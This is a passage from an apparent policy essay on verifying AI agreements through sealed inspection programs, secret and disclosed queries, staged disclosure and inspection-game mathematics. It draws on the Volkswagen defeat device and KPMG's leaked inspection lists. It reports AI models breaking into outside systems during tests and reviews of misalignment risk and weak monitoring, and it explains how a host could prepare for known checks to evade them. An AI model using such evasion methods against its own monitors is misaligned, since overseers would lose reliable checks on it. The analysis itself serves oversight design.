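Both systems look for common patterns and suppress or blur rare ones, but inspectors would mostly be looking for rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and no others of similar severity. Clio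 would probably have discarded a group that small, and a noisy count with ε = 0.1 couldn't have distinguished four from zero.

### Leaks outside the answer

The 80-bit limit covers only the words the program outputs. If the inspector can also see how long each answer took, to the nearest minute, and the times range from one to 20 minutes, the timing could carry another 4.3 bits per question, more than twice as much as the answer itself. Over 40 questions, that would add up to 173 bits.

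*Agentic Witnessing* suggests making every response take the same amount of time, such as 20 minutes, though Rowstron's prototype doesn't do this. A session of 40 questions would then take more than 13 hours. The program would also have to return "unsure" for any question it couldn't answer in time, and those responses would suggest which parts of the code are large or complicated.

Leaks through error messages are easy to overlook. An inspector who reads that the program couldn't open a file in a folder called "asynchronous-optimiser" learns what someone at the lab is working on. The inspector should see only the word "error", and the details should stay with the host.

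Lists of files need similar care. If the inspector had the list of file names and hashes that Rowstron's auditor receives, the names might reveal projects. The inspector could also hash a public file and look for a match in the list, which would confirm that the lab had a copy. The example lab prevents this kind of test by including random numbers in its evening hashes.

An inspector can also learn about the lab's research before asking anything, from the mock data used to write the analysis. The video platform Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data for this purpose. Beers and Toner describe the real dataset as linking each video's ID, title and tags to how strongly the company's algorithm recommended it. Researchers can see from a format like that what the company measures. An AI lab's configuration files might have 300 named settings, and each name shows something the lab considers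 worth adjusting. If the host makes the mock data by slightly altering real records, the inspector can learn the approximate settings, even if the sensitive names are disguised. Using values from published research would be safer.

Information can also leak from the inspector to the host. If inspectors explained a query to an AI lab in advance, as the researchers did with Dailymotion, they would reveal what they suspected. A question about one rack of chips on the night of 14 February could expose an informant if only four employees knew what ran there that night.

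Concealing the question might not be enough if the host can see which files the auditor reads. Rowstron's auditor requests each file from the host, and its final report, which only the host can decrypt, lists every question. Loading all the host's files into the enclave at the start would hide which ones the auditor opened, but the host could still read the questions in the report.

### What a short answer hides from the inspector

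An answer that reveals less about the host also gives the inspector less information. A "no", for example, doesn't show how close the host came to a "yes" or which evidence the program relied on.

Anthropic's public report on the risks from its models, published in August 2026, gives an example of a near miss. It said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A program that checked whether the factor exceeded two would have returned "no", as it would for a factor of 1.1.

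The inspected company and an outside reader can also disagree about whether the evidence shows that a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The program could answer "unsure" whenever a result came within a set margin of a limit, for example 10%. Adding this third answer raises the maximum leakage from one bit to about 1.6 bits, which seems a small increase in exchange for a warning that the result is close to the limit.

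A verdict can be right for a reason that won't last. Another part of the same report covered misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion, based on the internal version of the report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

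Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report changed part of the reviewers' judgement, leading them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A sealed program that could answer only whether the risk was low might have returned "yes" for either version. The inspector would not have known that the monitoring was weak, or that the answer could change with the next, more capable model.

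The review is limited as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

Underlying records can also show that an answer is wrong. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company noticed this only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and a scan of the missing set found a fourth incident. If the company had only had to give METR a number, it might never have gone back to the transcripts.

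In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions as possible. If evaluators examine a company and publish only a verdict, outsiders can't easily judge whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly.

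These arguments concern the scientific question of how dangerous AI systems are. They apply less to a treaty rule about the number of operations in a training run, where an inspector who trusts the program and the records needs little explanation. The inspector has good reason to want the evidence when the question calls for judgement, such as whether an algorithm is new.

### Staged disclosure

The parties can compromise by revealing more only when an earlier answer gives them a reason. At the example lab, the stages might look like this:

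| Stage | When it begins | What the inspector receives | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Every quarter | One of four words | 2 bits |
| Reasons | The answer is "yes" or "unsure" | Which of the rule's three conditions each of ten remaining jobs met | 30 bits |
| Extract | The host's explanation doesn't settle the matter | About 50 relevant lines of code for each disputed job, read at the lab | 16,000 bits per job |
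| Full record | The extract suggests a violation, or the host obstructs an earlier stage | All of that job's code and logs, perhaps 5 megabytes | 40 million bits |

The second stage gives the inspector a lot of useful information while leaking very little. A job that met the first two conditions, and that the program flagged because it couldn't determine the job's purpose, calls for a different follow-up from a job with a missing record. The host could also prepare its explanation before anyone read its code.

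METR's work with AI companies is a form of staged disclosure, in which evaluators see much more than the public does. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model, including the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and judged the redactions against four criteria. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would instead publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

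An evaluator can tell the public whether redacted material matters to its conclusions without revealing that material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report noted. This statement helps readers judge how far to rely on the published evidence and reveals almost nothing about the companies' research.

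The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research tested this approach on more sensitive material. METR had access to training metrics, computing use and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz summarises the main finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times.

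METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, it couldn't clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

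A treaty could bar the host from redacting the inspector's statement about whether the missing details affected the finding. If the two sides disagreed about a redaction, someone other than the host would have to decide.

Either side could also abuse the stages. An inspector might push for vague checks that often return "unsure", because each "unsure" can lead to access to the lab's code. Capping the number of jobs that can reach the third stage, perhaps at ten a quarter, would limit this. The cap should have an exception for strong evidence of a violation. A dishonest host would try to keep the first answer at "no", because a wrong "no" never triggers the next stage. Inspectors would therefore need to open a random sample of records, as with the AI auditor's encrypted reports, even from quarters when the program found nothing.

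## Disclosed and secret queries, and hosts that prepare for known checks

A host that knows the inspector's questions in advance can much more easily make sure that every answer is "no". But if the inspector keeps the questions secret, the host has to let a rival search its most valuable files without knowing what the rival is looking for. A signed query plan resolves this conflict in the host's favour, because no query runs until the host has read the plan.

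### Each side's case

The host can't certify software it hasn't read. An unread check might contain a hidden route for copying out secrets, or search for information unrelated to the agreement. A secret check would probably also make more mistakes, because the host couldn't help test it by supplying lawful jobs that resemble violations, as it does for disclosed checks. A lab could also complain that it's unfair to judge its research by a standard it can't see.

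The inspector objects that a host with a copy of the check can run it on its own records and change whatever triggers it before computing the day's hash. The hash would then protect the altered record. Reading the check also shows the host what the inspector isn't looking for.

The parties can remove part of the conflict by separating the query from the program that runs it. The program opens the files, applies the query as an input and prints the answer, and the host can read all of its code. If the final section of the program can print only one of four words, an unread query can't send out a file. It can only affect which word is printed, so each run reveals at most two bits. The host's remaining objection is that it doesn't know what those two bits are about.

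The parties can answer the complaint that secret checks are unfair by publishing the rules and keeping only the checks secret. A lab that knows what the agreement prohibits can comply without knowing how inspectors will look for violations.

### Volkswagen and the published test

American regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published standard driving patterns. Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits in 2006. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people responsible realised that they couldn't both meet the limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Engineers then wrote software that recognised the test patterns and reduced the emission controls at other times. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company sold about 590,000 of them in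 the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

The laboratory test measured emissions correctly, but only under conditions the software could recognise. Evidence of the deception began to emerge in March 2014, when West Virginia University published measurements taken on the road. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, and its staff blamed innocent technical problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, as Yacobucci (2015) records in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

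In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, and work under an independent monitor for at least three years. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the pollution they caused.

The EPA changed its testing a week after the notice. In a letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), the agency warned that it might add tests to the standard ones, using any driving conditions that a car could reasonably meet in normal use. The letter didn't describe the new tests. An EPA official said the carmakers "don't need to know," according to Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

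The expanded tests soon revealed higher nitrogen oxide emissions from some Fiat Chrysler vehicles in normal driving, the EPA said in an announcement carried by The Auto Channel (2017). The agency's investigation found at least eight pieces of software that the company hadn't disclosed. California's air regulator, CARB, put the number of cars and pickups involved at about 104,000 in *Fiat-Chrysler notified of violations of federal and California air quality regulations*. Fiat Chrysler settled the allegations in January 2019 with a recall and a $305 million civil penalty, according to the EPA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Clean Air Act Civil Settlement Information Sheet* (2019).

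The EPA kept very little secret. The emission limits were public, and so was the range of conditions the extra tests could cover. A carmaker whose vehicles were as clean on the road as in the laboratory did not need to know the details of those tests. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, with a public rule, an agreed scope for queries, and only the next query kept secret.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

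The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit American public companies. It keeps its method for selecting audits secret, and it doesn't reveal which audits it has chosen until it notifies the firm. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtained both the method and the secret selections. KPMG admitted the facts set out by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in its *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

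The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected for 2013. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official, who brought the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them. KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict which audits the board would select next, and the former official passed on confidential details of the selection process to help with the modelling.

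KPMG received the next list early enough to act on it. On 28 March 2016, a PCAOB employee read the names of 13 KPMG clients to a former colleague who then worked at the firm. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but it was still within the 45 days that professional standards allowed for assembling the files. Staff from its national office reviewed the files for seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. They told colleagues that the reviews were ordinary work.

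The inspections then went unusually well. The board made no comments on KPMG's work on general allowances for loan losses, which it had often criticised before, and picked out two of the reviewed audits as examples of quality to learn from. After the scheme came to light, the board inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on loan-loss allowances at six of them. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the banks were different, but the first results clearly gave the board too favourable a picture.

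In February 2017 KPMG received a list of 47 planned inspections while the audits were still in progress. A partner who got a warning about her audit suspected where it had come from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which informed the PCAOB.

In June 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved. The criminal cases against six individuals failed after an appeals court ruled in 2022 that a regulator's confidential information isn't property under the wire fraud law, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Judges threw out four guilty pleas, and the government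 dropped its cases against two people who had gone to trial. States that signed an AI agreement would need laws that specifically protect inspection plans.

The weeks KPMG had to assemble its files correspond to the hours between a job at the example lab and that evening's hash. KPMG has since shortened its window to two business days. The PCAOB's list was also vulnerable because it existed well before the inspections, and people who had seen it could change employers. If inspectors chose at random on the day of the inspection, nobody could leak the choice beforehand.

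### Secret selection in tax and audit

The IRS, the US tax agency, uses a secret formula to give tax returns a computer score that estimates how worthwhile an audit would be. The Internal Revenue Code allows the government to withhold how it selects returns if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this protection while courts were considering whether to release data used in the selection, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Long v. U.S.* In the IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), an agency lawyer said the IRS would also withhold the score of an individual return.

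A tax agency's secret rule affects only whom it audits. The tax law is public, and an audited taxpayer can see the questions, answer them and appeal. An inspector at an AI lab could likewise use a secret rule to choose which jobs to examine more closely, and a disclosed check to decide whether there was a violation.

A secret formula can still become outdated as people find new ways to cheat. *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, an early report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the IRS built its formula from randomly chosen returns. Random audits can reveal kinds of evasion that the formula doesn't yet detect. Inspectors could improve their queries in the same way by reading a random sample of a lab's jobs.

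Financial auditors must include some unpredictability in their choice of procedures, even with clients they trust. Both AS 2301, the American standard on responding to audit risks, and ISA 240, its international counterpart on fraud, require this. An auditor might test an account that would normally be too small to attract attention, change the date of a test, or visit a warehouse without notice. The rule exists because employees who know the auditor's habits can hide fraud where the auditor never looks. The standards are public, so a company knows to expect surprises, but it doesn't know which tests the auditor will choose.

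### Four ways to arrange the queries

| Design | What the host can verify | What the inspector can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Every line of the check, before it runs | Nothing |
| Disclosed pool with a random draw | Every check in the pool, and that the draw was fair | Which checks will run, until the draw |
| Secret query with a deposited hash | The program and its permitted outputs beforehand, and the query itself after the inspector reveals it | The query, until the agreed date |
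| Secret query in an enclave, behind an agreed filter | The program, the filter and the outputs, and that the query passed the filter | The query, possibly for good |

Fully disclosing a check works well if the only practical way to pass it is to comply. A limit on total operations nearly meets this condition if secured equipment does the counting, because knowing the limit doesn't help the host change the count. Checks that rely on names, descriptions or familiar patterns in code are poorly suited to full disclosure, because the host controls all of these.

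The inspector commits to a query by depositing its hash, as the lab does with its records, and encrypts the query so that only the enclave can open it. The enclave confirms that the query matches the hash, runs it, and signs the answer together with the hash. After an agreed delay, perhaps a year, the inspector reveals the query. The host can then check that this is the query that ran, decide whether it was proper, and run it on its own records to confirm the answer. The hash prevents the inspector from presenting an innocent query in place of an abusive one, but as with a secret filter, the host learns of any abuse too late to prevent it.

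In the fourth design, a filter approved by both sides checks each query inside the enclave before it runs and rejects anything outside the agreed scope. The strictest filter would be ordinary code that accepts only queries built from agreed parts, such as the speed of the links between chips, the number of chips and whether a job changed a model's parameters. The host could check the list of parts to confirm that no combination covered anything else. A filter for questions in plain language would need a language model, and the inspector could rehearse against a copy of that model until an improper question got through, much as a host could rehearse against an AI auditor.

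An enclave can hide questions from the owner of the system under test, as it did in the Gemini pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe. But a secret query gives the host a new reason to attack an enclave in its own building, because a successful attack could reveal what the inspector was looking for.

Small clusters that both sides secure have a related problem. In the three-cluster design, every cluster runs the same query, including the cluster the host supplied. The host might later recover the query from that cluster's storage, unless the guards kept or destroyed that storage.

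The parties could combine the last two designs. The filter would stop most abuse in advance, and the later disclosure would expose any query that got past it. A "yes" to a secret query should lead only to a second check or a human reader, not directly to an accusation, because the host has had no chance to point out errors in the query.

### Drawing 20 checks from 200

Suppose the host and the inspector agree on a pool of 200 checks, and the host reads them all. At the end of each quarter they draw 20 at random and run only those. The example lab has run an experiment that ten of the 200 checks would detect. The chance that a draw misses all ten is

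(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34,

so one inspection catches the violation about 66% of the time. If the inspectors make three independent draws, the chance that all three miss it is 0.34³, or about 4%, and they catch it about 96% of the time. The second and third draws can use the same quarter's records, provided the lab has to keep them. To reach 95% with a single draw, the parties would have to run about 51 checks.

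The chance of detection can fall to zero if the host learns the draw early. A host that knew the 20 checks before running its experiment could prepare only for those. It could also leave its records unchanged and wait for a quarter in which none of the ten came up, which would happen about one time in three.

The draw should therefore take place after the lab has handed over the quarter's last evening hash. It could go like this:

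1. Each side picks a long random number and sends the other its hash.
2. Both sides reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They add the two numbers, and a public formula turns the sum into a selection of 20 checks.

Neither side can steer the result, because each fixes its number before seeing the other's. However, the side that reveals second sees the result first and might refuse to continue if it dislikes it. The agreement would have to treat a refusal by the host as a missing answer and make the inspector forfeit the draw if it refuses.

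If a program can run all 200 checks quickly and combine the results into one answer, the parties should run them all instead of drawing a sample. Drawing a sample makes sense when each check takes substantial time or reveals more about the lab. For example, an AI auditor needs about 11 minutes for a broad question, and 200 separate answers of up to two bits each could reveal up to 400 bits, compared with 40 bits from 20 answers.

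### Inspection games

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch violations by someone who may gain from them. Research on these games began in the early 1960s with studies for the US arms control agency. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends ordinary statistical testing to cases where the person being inspected can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

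*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. If inspectors check everyone, all passengers pay and the checks bring in no fines, but if they check nobody, no one pays. Each side can exploit any predictable behaviour by the other, so the only stable solution is for inspectors to choose passengers at random. The best rate is the fare divided by the fine, which is one passenger in 20 here. At that rate, a fare-dodger saves €3 on each trip and loses an average of €3 in fines. Doubling the fine would halve the number of checks needed.

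In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that fines from ticket inspections covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. The inspectors checked tickets at roughly the model's recommended rate. Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't truly random, partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking.

Arms control adds the possibility that an inspection misses a violation. Let *d* be what the host gains from an undetected violation, *b* what it loses if the inspector detects one, and *β* the chance that an inspection misses it. The host does better by complying if

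*β* < *b* / (*b* + *d*).

One draw of 20 checks has a *β* of 0.34, which deters the host only if the gain is less than about twice the penalty. With three draws, *β* is about 0.04, and the gain can be up to about 24 times the penalty. A lab or its government might value a secret research advance very highly, and penalties between states are often weak. If the gain were ten times the penalty, *β* would have to be below about 0.09, so one draw wouldn't be enough but three would. These figures assume that the host knows the odds and weighs gains against losses calmly, which a government that believed it was in a race might not do.

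An inspector who expects the host to comply has little reason to keep inspecting, especially if inspections sometimes cause false alarms. The host can anticipate this and cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this problem by credibly announcing in advance how sensitive the check will be, which researchers call *inspector leadership*. This suggests publishing the odds of detection and hiding only the outcome of each draw.

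The timing of inspections matters as well. In von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and the host can count how many the inspector has used. With one inspection left, *n* periods to go, and a penalty equal to *b* times the gain, the inspector should inspect now with probability

1 / (*n* + *b*).

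If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector should make the year's one visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit hasn't happened yet, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The visit therefore has a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 40% chance of falling in the last. If the inspector commits to these odds, the host complies until the visit. After that, the host can violate safely for the rest of the year.

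An AI inspector can improve on this in two ways. In von Stengel's model, a violation in a period without an inspection is never punished, but a lab's committed records still exist months later. A query in December can cover January, so the host can't be sure that any quarter is safe for a violation. The inspector can also have the enclave run an encrypted query every quarter, with some new and others repeating old questions, so that the host can't tell when the inspector has run out of new ones.

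### Broad checks and narrow checks

A narrow check looks for one sign of a violation, such as a call to a particular function, so a host that knows about the check has to change only that sign. A broad check measures something the host can hardly change without ending the violation. For example, carmakers have known since 2015 that regulators may test their cars in ordinary driving conditions, but knowing this helps a cheat far less than knowing a published driving pattern, because the easiest way to pass in all the conditions drivers normally meet is to build a clean car.

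At the example lab, the chip-time accounting and the random reruns are both broad checks. Even a host that had read their code would still have to explain every chip-hour and reproduce every result. Small experiments could escape the accounting, but a cheating host would have to construct a consistent false history, which takes much more work than changing a few names.

Broad checks are harder to evade than narrow ones. If the 200 checks in the pool are narrow and the host has read them, it may be able to redesign its experiment so that only two would detect it. If many are broad, the same experiment might set off 40.

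| Checks that would detect the violation | Chance that one draw of 20 catches it | Chance that three draws catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 47% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% |
| 40 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Drawing checks at random doesn't help if the host has found a way to pass every check in the pool. The inspector therefore needs some overlapping checks, so that a disguise that works against one probably fails against another.

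Broad checks burden the host more because they read more of its records, are more likely to flag unusual but lawful jobs, and may need a human to resolve the flags. A host might reasonably prefer narrow secret checks to broad disclosed ones, since a narrow check exposes less of its research if the query stays within scope.

### When a secret query wears out

Each use of a secret query gives the host some information about it. A "yes" usually ends the secrecy at once, because the follow-up questions show the host which job matched and why. If the answer is "no" after a real violation, a dishonest host learns that its disguise worked and can use it again. The host can also work out a query from lawful jobs by noticing which kinds tend to produce an "unsure". People can leak secrets too, as they did at the PCAOB.

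Suppose the host has a 10% chance of working out or obtaining a query each time the inspector uses it. The chance that the host knows the query is 34% after four uses and 52% after seven. The inspector might not notice, because a "no" looks the same whether or not the host has learned to pass the query.

Inspectors should therefore retire secret queries on a schedule, without waiting for proof of a leak. Before revealing a query, they should run it on every earlier quarter whose records the lab still holds. The host committed to those records without knowing the query, so the test is fair even if the host learns the query the next day. The retired query can then join the disclosed pool. It will catch less there, but the host will still have to pass it, and a careless violator may fail.

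This arrangement needs a steady supply of new queries. If the inspector introduced one each quarter and disclosed it a year later, four would be secret at any time. AI systems could draft many candidates with little effort, but the inspector would have to test them on invented records and planted violations, which would not include the host's own lawful records that look like violations. The inspector should also avoid writing variations on a retired query, because a host that has prepared for the original may pass those as well.

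### Secret queries as a tool for spying

An inspector could use a secret query to learn whether the lab had adopted a certain unpublished method, was working for its country's armed forces, or had found a flaw in another country's software. The answer to one well-chosen query could be more valuable than the rest of the inspection. Secret queries could also expose customers' data in AI agent transcripts. For example, a government could use a query supposedly about "restricted research" to find out whether a named dissident had used the lab's products.

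Scher considers this kind of misuse a major risk of verification in general. He warns that without adequate safeguards, inspection tools could be used for political repression, suppressing legitimate research or excessive surveillance. A query that nobody outside the inspector's organisation can read would be especially easy to misuse.

A filter written in ordinary code is the strongest safeguard, because an inspector can't ask about a person or a military contract if the list of permitted query parts includes neither. A shared log of rejected queries, like the one for failed appeals, would also reveal whether an inspector kept testing the limits of the scope.

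Requiring the inspector to reveal every query later, for example after a year, would add a penalty for improper ones. A state that asked an improper question would know that the host would eventually find out. The host could then demand compensation or suspend secret queries for a time, while still allowing queries from the disclosed pool. The agreement would have to treat any query the inspector refused to reveal as improper. Even so, an inspector might accept the penalty if the answer was valuable enough, or if it expected the agreement to collapse before the query was revealed.

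The parties could instead ask someone independent to read each secret query before it runs. For searches of suspected secret projects, Scher suggests warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to appoint. Such a judge could also approve secret queries, with technical advisers to explain what the code would do. The host would get the kind of independent hearing that American trading firms wanted before regulators could see their source code, but it would not see the query. The judge and advisers would know what the inspector planned to ask, and either side might try to recruit them.
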